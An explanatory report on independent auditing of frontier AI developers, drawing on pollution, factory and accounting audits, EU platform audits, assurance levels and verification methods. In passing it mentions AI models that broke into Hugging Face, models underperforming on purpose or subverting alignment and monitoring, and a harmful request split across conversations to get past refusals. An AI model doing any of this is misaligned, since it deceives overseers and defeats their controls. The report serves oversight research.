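Since 1996, industrial plants in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and boiler gases, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator. The High Court of Gujarat, which introduced the system, set rules meant to keep auditors honest. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

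Audit prices suggested that these rules were not working. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements they reported.

The researchers took all 473 plants that needed a private audit in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

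- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

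Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old rules, whose auditors did not expect it. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

Under the old rules, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. For suspended particles in boiler gases, 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat readings.

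| All pollutants | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the repeat checks | 55.7% | About 61.5% |
| Further readings that auditors wrongly reported as within the limit | 28.8% | 5.4% |
| Approximate share of violations that auditors passed | 65% | 14% |

The last line follows from the other two, assuming auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation. It shows how informative an auditor's approval was. An observer who was 80% confident that a plant was within the limit would become about 86% confident after a pass under the old rules, and about 97% after a pass under the new ones. In the earlier hypothetical example of a developer that could shop among five auditors, 67% of false claims passed, which is close to what happened in Gujarat.

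Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once. Their reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants in the comparison group. Nearly all of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, since capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose.

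The way the regulator enforced the limits probably explains this pattern. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit. The dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest report, and they cut their pollution the most. An honest AI audit might likewise change little if the developer has nothing to fear from a bad result.

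### Why nobody knows which reform worked

Every plant under the new rules got the whole package, and the sample was too small to test the parts separately. The experiment therefore shows that the package worked, but not which parts made it work. A legislature that copied only the central payment pool might not get the same result.

When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations. The bonus may have caused this, but something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old rules soon after a surprise check there.

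Duflo and colleagues argue that higher fees, repeat checks and random assignment of auditors depend on one another. An auditor who is paid more but faces no checks can simply keep the extra money. Repeat checks are less effective if plants can still choose their auditors, because an auditor known for leniency will keep winning clients. Random assignment doesn't help if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

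Simple arithmetic shows why selection and checking work together. Suppose an auditor has n equally valuable clients and finds a violation at one of them. If it reports the violation, it loses that client with probability q. If it hides the violation, somebody finds out with probability d, and the auditor then loses its licence and all n clients. Leaving conscience aside, honesty pays when

d × n > q.

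An auditor with two clients, and a 50% chance of losing one by reporting honestly, has a financial reason to be honest only if the chance that a dishonest report is discovered is above 25%. If the government assigns auditors and clients cannot dismiss them, the chance of losing a client by reporting honestly is close to zero, and even occasional checks are enough to give auditors a financial reason to be honest.

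### Factory inspections

Many companies that buy from factories abroad use outside auditors to look for labour abuses. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits, covering 5,819 factories in 66 countries, according to Human Rights Watch. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit, and when an auditor had visited the factory before. Less trained or less experienced teams also reported fewer, as did all-male teams. *Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), a summary of the research from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, adds that training in auditing affected how many violations auditors reported, while higher educational credentials did not.

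These findings agree with those from Gujarat but are weaker evidence, because nobody went back to count the violations that auditors had missed. Factories that pay for their own audits may be better run, and a factory may have fixed some problems by the time the same auditor returns. Still, auditors gave Human Rights Watch examples of requests to delete findings, or to pass on the more serious ones orally or in separate emails.

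### Enron and the inspection of auditors

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited Enron and also sold it consulting services. In 2000 it earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other work. Together these fees were less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, so by the arithmetic above Andersen should have been very careful. But the partners who handled Enron's account depended on it far more than the firm did. The risk of losing thousands of clients restrains an audit firm only if the people who sign the report bear that risk too.

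Andersen collapsed in 2002, and Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues recount that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change audit firms regularly. Congress did not require it.

The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and publishes the results. Its main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. For the Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), this share rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. Across all inspected firms, the share was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024, according to the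 PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025).

The board picks most audits because they look risky, so those figures overstate the problem. Nor do they mean that auditors lied in nearly half of their reports. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry group, points out in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that an audit can lack evidence even if the accounts are correct, and that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. This is a fair defence of the accounts but a weaker one of the auditors, because a signature adds little assurance if the auditor would have signed without checking.

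In 2025 the Big Four's rate fell to 8%. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog, questions whether auditors improved that much in a year. EY's rate alone fell from 37% in 2023 to 5% in 2025. If the earlier trend had continued, the combined rate would have been between 14% and 17%. Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The post says any explanation is speculative because the law keeps the inspection process confidential. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports no such drop in a survey of regulators around the world, where the share of inspected audits with a finding rose from 34% in 2024 to 35% in 2025.

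Inspecting auditors works only if the inspector stays independent. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether audits have improved or inspections have become more lenient. Illinois's AI law doesn't create an inspector of auditors, so this problem hasn't arisen there yet.

### The first audits of large online platforms

The closest precedent in technology is the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to commission and pay for an independent audit every year. The act bans fees that depend on the result. It also bars auditors from auditing a platform if they sold it other services in the previous 12 months, or from serving it for more than ten years in a row. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) analyses the first 19 audit reports, which appeared in late 2024.

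Three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the 19 Digital Services Act (DSA) audits, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). X hired the consultancy FTI, and Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, a specialist firm. Many of the large firms already had business relationships with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments*.

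Adding up Zornetta's counts for each platform gives 1,305 conclusions about duties that applied to it.

| Auditor's conclusion | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Complied | 1,063 | 81% |
| Partly complied | 93 | 7% |
| Did not comply | 39 | 3% |
| No conclusion, because of an official investigation | 53 | 4% |
| No conclusion, mostly for lack of evidence | 57 | 4% |

Auditors declined to conclude about 8% of the time, and the refusals were concentrated at nine platforms. Some refusals were reasonable. For example, Zalando's auditor would not judge how the shopping site dealt with official dispute-settlement bodies because the European Commission had not yet published a list of them, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025).

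In the second round of Digital Services Act audits, published in late 2025, auditors gave negative overall opinions to 19 of the 23 platforms that paid them, although a platform could receive one while meeting most of its duties. These counts come from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), and KPMG is one of the auditors.

Auditors were much more lenient about the platforms' duty to assess and reduce risks to society, such as harm to public health or civic debate. Of the platforms' duties, this one is most like a frontier developer's because neither has a settled standard. Albert found that auditors mostly checked whether a process and its paperwork existed. In the first round, only X received negative conclusions on this duty. The auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok gave no opinion because the Commission was already investigating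 those platforms.

The auditors offered no judgement in the cases where the public had most reason to want one. They were following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry body that includes the large audit firms. The group's stated reason is that the Commission may have evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

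FTI ignored the guidance and concluded that X had failed to assess and reduce some risks properly. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, arguing that the Commission might reach a different view. It then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the industry group. BDO withheld its opinion wherever X was under investigation. X had nine findings of non-compliance in the first round and none in the second, though the overall audit opinion was still negative because of the investigations.

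Other auditors can see that FTI wrote the most critical report on these risks and lost X as a client a year later, though this doesn't prove that X dismissed FTI for being strict. FTI had also been lenient in places. It found that X gave researchers proper access to its public data, although the Commission preliminarily found the opposite.

Wikipedia is a counterexample. It was the only platform without a negative finding in the first round of audits. It kept the same auditor for the second round, and that auditor gave it the highest share of negative findings of any platform.

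### Three ways to choose and pay an AI auditor

The proposals for AI differ mainly in who chooses the auditor and whether the auditor needs a licence.

| Rule | Where it appears | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The developer picks and pays | Illinois's law, the White House accord | Platform audits, and factory audits paid for by the supplier |
| The developer picks from a licensed list and pays | FRONTIER Act, for adequacy assessments | Gujarat's old rules |
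| The government assigns, and a central fund pays | ARI's blueprint, for one of its two verifiers | Gujarat's new rules, combined with repeat checks and bonuses |

Gujarat's old system suggests that licensing alone does not make auditors report honestly. Plants there had to choose certified auditors, who had to meet technical standards and could lose their certificates, but the auditors still left about 65% of violations unreported. The regulator thought audit reports so unreliable that it gave them only a cursory review. The FRONTIER Act would give officials more control over auditors, but only if officials used their powers.

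Assigning auditors to companies removes the auditors' incentive to be lenient, but it gives power to whoever makes the assignments. After the unexplained order that withdrew two of Anthropic's models in June, a developer might reasonably fear that officials would choose a hostile auditor. Choosing at random among qualified auditors, as in Gujarat, would largely address that fear. The fund would also need to pay enough for a thorough audit, because a low flat fee gives auditors a reason to do as little as possible.

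Choosing auditors by lot every year would waste effort, since an auditor may need months to understand how a developer trains and tests its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client takes a lot of work. But auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before, so assignments should have a time limit. Three years, the limit in Gujarat, seems a more sensible starting point than the ten allowed for platform auditors.

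The repeat check is the hardest part of the Gujarat package to copy. An official could rerun a test on the same version of a model and compare the scores, or check an auditor's account of the run logs, but nobody can repeat a measurement of whether a risk is "low". A bonus for accuracy would therefore work for claims about procedures and test scores, but not for the broadest claims about safety.

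### Too few auditors and too much dependence

Only a handful of companies are large frontier developers, so a specialist AI auditor might have one or two clients. By the earlier arithmetic, if an auditor's only client is certain to leave after a bad report, the auditor has no financial reason to be honest even when discovery is certain, because it loses the client either way. At the 8% chance of discovery in the earlier example of government repeat examinations, an auditor would need at least 13 clients for honesty to be more profitable, which is more than the industry could supply.

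A large accounting firm could lose many other clients if it were caught reporting dishonestly, but it may not know much about AI safety. European rules offer a partial solution by letting several organisations combine their expertise for a platform audit, as long as each is independent. An accounting firm could examine the records while a team of safety researchers judged the tests.

The small pool of auditors also makes assignment less useful. If only three auditors are qualified and two are excluded because they recently worked for the developer, a random draw can only pick the third. And when a few firms do most of the audits, they can settle on a common practice that suits them, as the platform auditors did when they agreed not to judge matters under investigation.

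Evaluators can depend on a developer even if it pays them nothing. METR, for example, needed Anthropic's cooperation to test Mythos 5.2 before its release. An evaluator may worry that a developer it criticises too sharply will not invite it back. This does not always keep evaluators quiet. METR and Redwood Research corrected OpenAI's explanation of the Hugging Face attack in a review that OpenAI had requested. But a legal right of access would address this dependence, and a central fund would not.

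The hope of a job at the laboratory creates a similar problem, whoever pays for the audit. A long ban on working for any AI company would drive away the people auditors most need. A shorter ban on joining the company they examined would restrict them less and remove the most direct conflict. The same concern applies to regulators who used to be auditors. CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests that Congress ask whether former Big Four staff at the PCAOB and the Securities and Exchange Commission stayed out of decisions about their former firms.

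### When reputation has kept auditors honest

Defenders of letting companies pay their own auditors reply that auditors depend on their reputations. There is some support for this even in Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *What Does Reputation Buy?* that some auditors did good work despite the poor average. The better auditors seemed to earn more, although the estimates are imprecise, and their clients received fewer costly penalties. The regulator apparently trusted some auditors more than others, which gave companies a reason to pay for a reputable one.

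The researchers think good auditors may use their reputation to shield selected clients from scrutiny. An auditor could therefore be honest about most companies but lenient with a favoured one.

Credit rating agencies also have well-known names to protect. In their pollution study, Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

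A strict auditor may still find work. Zornetta lists FTI as the auditor of AliExpress in December 2025, so the firm that X dropped appears to have gained another large platform as a client. A developer with good safety practices might prefer a strict auditor because approval from a lenient one would be unconvincing.

That works only if customers and regulators can tell strict auditors from lenient ones. In accounting, public inspections help them do this. In 2025, EY and Deloitte each had a deficiency rate of 5%, while two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. AI auditors will have no such record when Illinois's requirement begins in 2028. A regulator could start one by repeating some of their tests and publishing the results under each auditor's name.

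## What an auditor has to see

An honest auditor can still approve a false claim if the company shows the auditor too little. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators of advanced AI models had only the access that any customer has. Customer access lets an evaluator see how a model answers questions, but not how the company tested it, what other models the company has, or who approved the release.

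Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, published the paper when he launched AVERI, a nonprofit institute that promotes independent audits (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). Several co-authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which could do such audits. They would gain if auditing spread, but their account of what each kind of access reveals is specific enough for a sceptic to dispute.

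### Four levels of assurance

The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade an audit by how much confidence it justifies. The auditor relies mostly on what the company says at the lowest level, and assumes the company may be trying to deceive it at the highest.

| Level | Access | Duration | Could catch | Would miss | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system through a programming interface, with filters on or off; a few internal documents; key staff | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | All frontier AI, as a minimum |
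| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the inner workings of key systems; versions without safeguards; samples of logs; decision records; staff from several departments | Months at least | Careless testing; selective reporting; practice that departs from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | The most advanced developers, as a near-term goal |
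| AAL-3, high | All models, processes and relevant staff; detailed accounts of computing use | Several years, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion; tampered hardware | Nobody yet; research and trials |
| AAL-4, very high | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice and several independent teams | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in cryptography | Nobody yet; perhaps international agreements |

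Brundage and colleagues suggest, as one example, counting a developer among the "most advanced" if in the past year it has produced a system no more than three months behind the best available. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 audits to become practical by the middle of the year and audits at the two higher levels perhaps in 2027, but only if companies and funders invested in the methods.

The value of each level depends on why claims are false. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 companies make a false claim. Suppose documents would expose eight of those claims, another eight rest on careless or selective testing, three involve concealment, and one involves a deception good enough to fool an AAL-3 audit. As before, each audit passes 90% of true claims.

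| Audit | False claims that pass | Confidence after a pass | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | 12 of 20 | 86% | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | 4 of 20 | 95% | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | 1 of 20 | 99% | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are the paper's rough estimates, and the mix of false claims is invented. With this mix, AAL-2 provides most of the benefit. If most false claims were lies, only the higher levels would help much.

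### Why the company and not only the model

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation, because an accurate finding about one model can give a false impression of the company's risk. A developer has many models, including research versions, early builds for business partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face in July was an unreleased research prototype, so an audit of OpenAI's released products would not have covered it.

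A product can also become more dangerous while the model inside it stays the same. The company may connect it to a new tool, loosen a filter, or send some customers' questions to a different model. Parts that seem safe separately can be dangerous together. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation might still carry it out in pieces across many conversations linked by software.

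Security raises a similar problem. A company may protect its public service well but its model weights badly. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the filters an auditor had tested. According to the paper, thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies.

The auditor has to examine the company's models and the software around them, its computing hardware and what the company uses it for, and how its people make decisions. Computing records are useful because even a secret training run needs chips. The drawback of such a broad audit is that a verdict on a whole company is harder to refute than a verdict on one test, so the auditor should still report which specific claims they checked.

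### One claim, examined at each level

Suppose a developer publishes this sentence: "We tested the final model for dangerous biological capability before release and it fell below our threshold." The sentence could mislead readers even if every part of it is true.

| Words | How they could mislead | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| "We tested" | The company ran the test five times and reported the lowest score, or allowed the model one short attempt per question | The complete run log, with prompts and settings |
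| "the final model" | The tested version had safeguards and refused many questions, or the released product had tools that the tested one lacked | Fingerprints of both versions, and a record of later changes |
| "dangerous biological capability" | A multiple-choice quiz stood in for practical laboratory skills | The questions, and interviews with the biologists who chose them |
| "before release" | Employees had already used the model for months, or managers approved the release before the results arrived | Dates of first internal use, testing and approval |
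| "below our threshold" | The company raised the threshold after seeing the score | Dated drafts of the threshold, and the decision record |

A fingerprint here is a short code that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file.

An auditor needs the run log to check whether a published score was picked from several runs. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and the model's true average score is 0.82, but scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a single run will fall below the threshold about 25% of the time, and the lowest of five runs will do so about 77% of the time. If only the lowest score were published, it would be genuine, but readers would have no way of knowing about the other four runs.

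Auditors can seldom settle such questions from public documents. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) reviewed three of the most detailed model reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They still found omissions in the companies' descriptions of their chemical and biological tests.

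An AAL-1 auditor would put its own biology questions to the version the company called final, with the filters on and then off. It would read the test report and talk to the person in charge. It would notice if the model readily gave dangerous answers, or if the report was dated after the release. But it would have to trust that the company had tested this version and had run the test only once.

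An auditor working at AAL-2 could ask for a sample of the original logs and rerun part of the test on a version of the model without safeguards. It would look for signs that the model had deliberately underperformed, and compare statistical patterns in the answers to check that customers were getting the same model. It would also read the release checklist and separately interview the people who wrote the questions, ran the test and approved the release. An engineer might remember a high score that never reached the committee. These checks should expose the refusals and the raised threshold, and the extra runs if they appear in the sampled logs.

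At AAL-3, the auditor could have followed the test and the release decision as they happened. Records of computing use might have led it to an undisclosed variant with extra biology training. If the company gave the model a tool for designing DNA a month after release, automated monitoring would flag the change, and the earlier finding would lapse until the auditor had reassessed the model. An AAL-4 auditor would also check for forged logs by comparing them with evidence from the hardware and the work of other audit teams.

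The auditor may need the records of older models too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a common shortcut in which a company checks whether a new model scores consistently lower on biology tests than one it has already assessed. A mistake about the older model then carries over to the new one. As with Anthropic's DNA-fragment test, the auditor could use complete records to confirm the score, but not what it implies about danger.

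### Compliance reviews and independent tests

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, has worked out how an outsider could check a company against its own safety framework. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, sort the evidence into four groups:

- Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows how the company intends to govern itself.
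- Procedural evidence, such as internal reports and approval emails, shows whether it has put those intentions into practice.
- Operational evidence comes from interviewing staff, attending meetings and watching people do the work.
- Technical evidence includes test results, system logs and the reviewer's own tests.

For the biology claim, an auditor could use the organisation chart to find who must approve a release, and an email to confirm that this person approved it. An interview might reveal whether the approver had read the results, which would be in the log. Homewood and colleagues rate logs and test results as highly confidential, but staff interviews as only moderately confidential. A company worried about secrets could therefore start by allowing interviews, which the Illinois audit clause does not mention.

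The reviewer also needs something definite to check. One solution is to translate each broad promise into specific controls. For example, a company that promises to keep a safety case accurate after release might have to assign two named employees to monitor it, review possible threats every quarter, and hold a staff meeting about the safety case after each new release. The reviewer would then test a random sample of the controls. This would make vague frameworks easier to audit, but a company that wrote its own controls could choose easy ones.

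Homewood and colleagues outline a minimal, a more ambitious and a comprehensive review. In the minimal review, a large accounting firm reads only structural documents, and the company announces only that a review took place. That would provide hardly any assurance, because both careful and careless companies have organisation charts. In the comprehensive review, accountants and technical experts use all four kinds of evidence, the company delays certain actions until it complies in key areas, and it publishes a summary.

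The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, takes a narrower view of access. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes three functions of outside assessment. Confirmation means examining the company's own work by repeating tests, reviewing their design, or checking whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Robustness means testing the model with the assessor's own methods, including attempts to break the model's safeguards. Supplementation means lending the company expertise or staff it lacks, which the forum acknowledges is less about evaluating safety claims.

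The distinction is helpful because companies can describe all three as "external testing". A biologist who helps write the company's questions may improve the test, but this gives the public no independent view of the result. The forum also acknowledges the limits of confirmation. A reviewer of a test's design cannot catch mistakes in running it, and someone who reads only the safety argument learns how the safeguards are supposed to work, not how they work in practice.

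The forum differs most from Brundage and colleagues on how much to give assessors. The forum says they should get "only the minimum information necessary". For independent testing, it thinks a representative version of the model may be enough and one with less safety training may "potentially be helpful". Brundage and colleagues consider versions without safeguards essential for estimating the worst a model could do. Brundage and colleagues have the stronger case on the biology claim, because a low score from a model that refuses to answer shows only that the refusals worked during the test. The representative version is the right one for testing a different claim, that the safeguards are hard to break.

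### What companies have let assessors see and publish

METR reviewed Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk, the danger that a model secretly works against its developer, in October 2025 and March 2026. In one review, it read an unredacted report, had more access than in any of its earlier evaluations, and agreed with Anthropic's assessment. Despite this unusual openness, Brundage and colleagues place METR's work on the reports at only AAL-1, the lowest level, where they count it among the first audits.

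An auditor's right to publish matters as much as its access. In an earlier METR evaluation, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR said it had not changed its conclusions at OpenAI's request, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

The investigation after the Hugging Face attack had better terms for publication but little time. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They stated that they had noted every redaction by OpenAI that was important to their conclusions, so readers can at least tell where the published evidence is incomplete.

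METR reported in October that its trial stress test of OpenAI's internal monitoring found several new vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

In November 2026, OpenAI began longer assessments with four organisations, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them aligned and under control. The staff will see selected unreleased models, training data and monitoring records. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's alignment tests capture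 behaviour such as deception.

The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, the work is mostly supplementation.

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI has unusually clear rules on publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so.

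An engineer might tell Apollo Research that OpenAI switched off monitoring during one training run. If the logs show this, Apollo Research can publish it. If there are no logs and OpenAI will not confirm the story, readers will learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip and may help staff talk more freely. But it gives OpenAI the most control over evidence that only employees have. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should, like financial auditors, draw a negative conclusion when a company withholds access without a good reason.

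Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of that. Mowshowitz agrees but welcomes the pilots, since no law required them. Apollo Research's pilot resembles an AAL-2 audit in length and much of its access, but it covers only one danger, not the whole company.

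### Secrets, security and delay

Companies' most serious objection is that every outsider with access is another way for secrets to leak. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found third parties caused 247 security incidents at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. That is only about 12 a year, but one theft of a frontier model's weights could do more harm than most of those incidents.

A company can take well-tested precautions, such as making auditors work in a supervised room, recording every file they open, and giving each person access to only part of the material. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Outside reviewers can also improve security by finding weaknesses. Anthropic already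 holds an outside certificate for its information security.

Most checks don't require the weights. An auditor can examine the biology claim at AAL-2 with logs, interviews and controlled use of the model. The risk that the weights could be stolen is a good reason for caution about AAL-3, but a weak reason to withhold run logs.

Companies also fear that an auditor who works for several developers will carry ideas from one to another. Businesses considering a merger face the same problem and often solve it with "clean teams", people who can see the other company's secrets but take no part in decisions where they could exploit them. AI companies have already discussed limiting who can see biological test results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes a preliminary scheme that would make some information public, share some only with trusted experts and keep the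 rest private.

Delay is harder to avoid. If a developer releases a model every three months and an audit takes four, each report will describe a model that a newer one has already replaced. Brundage and colleagues propose timing each check according to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine management and security once or twice a year, review training runs and releases as they occur, and use software to watch for changes in the product. That would leave only a short check to do just before a release. The Frontier Model Forum notes that reviews of test design are most valuable early, when the company can still improve the test.

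Homewood and colleagues point out that an audit can also create legal trouble, because evidence that staff knew of a danger and did nothing could help someone prove negligence in court. This is a real risk for the company, but hardly a reason for the public to want less auditing. The risk does give employees a motive to withhold information, so auditors need to be able to interview them in private.

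### Checking without disclosure

Three techniques could let a company prove some facts about a test while keeping its secrets.

Signed logs are the simplest form of evidence. The developer's computers calculate a fingerprint of each test record, and each new fingerprint also covers the one before it. Every day the developer signs the latest fingerprint with a secret digital key and sends it to an outsider. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the records' contents, but if someone later deletes four high scores, the remaining records will no longer match it.

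This proves that nobody has changed the log since the developer sent the fingerprint. It cannot prove that the entries were true when the computer wrote them, or that nobody ran another test on a machine outside the system. The technique is mature, and web browsers have long relied on similar logs to expose forged website certificates. Brundage and colleagues reserve its use across all of an AI company's computers for AAL-4, but a developer could fairly easily use it for a single biology test.

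Secure hardware can show which model an auditor tested. Some processors have a protected area, called an enclave, and a secret key from the manufacturer. When the developer loads a model and a test program into the enclave, the processor calculates their fingerprints and signs a statement that links them to the result. The auditor checks the signature and compares the model's fingerprint with that of the released version. The enclave can also hide the auditor's questions from the developer, so the developer cannot train the model on them.

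If the processor is sound, a valid statement shows that a particular model and program produced a particular score. It shows that customers are using that model only if the servers that run the public product issue such statements too. The developer usually owns the machines, so it could tamper with them. In *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted signing keys from modern secure processors with less than $1,000 of equipment. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has tried enclave testing with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, but Brundage and colleagues report that the trials had so far used only small systems not in commercial use.

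Cryptographic proofs would remove the need to trust the processor. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, runs the model on a question, and produces a mathematical proof that the answer came from those weights. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. In principle, the proof could also cover the scoring, so the developer could prove a score of 0.78 while keeping the model's answers secret.

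Such a proof confirms only the calculation, so it would be equally valid for a badly chosen question or for a model that the company never released. It is also slow to produce. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports needing up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, a test with 1,000 questions would take about ten days on the same equipment, and frontier models are much larger. Brundage and colleagues place a related proof, of how a company trained its model, at AAL-3, which they thought very difficult at best in 2026. For the next few years, auditors who want to check a biology score without taking the weights away will probably have to rely on signed logs, enclaves and a supervised room at the developer's office.

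## Whether a model's safety can be measured well enough to certify

Even an honest auditor with every log, every version of the model and a private interview with every employee would have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and there is no agreed way to measure that risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, supports outside auditing but worries that current talk of verification is "putting the cart before the horse". Companies rarely make claims about loss of control that evidence could clearly confirm or refute. Good scores on alignment tests are also hard to interpret, because training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests.

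If Cotra is right, an auditor who certified a model as safe today would be guessing. Part of the difficulty is statistical and would arise with any product.

### What a clean run of tests proves

Suppose an auditor gives a model 1,000 tasks and it never fails. If the model's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run of n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time, so

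(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n.

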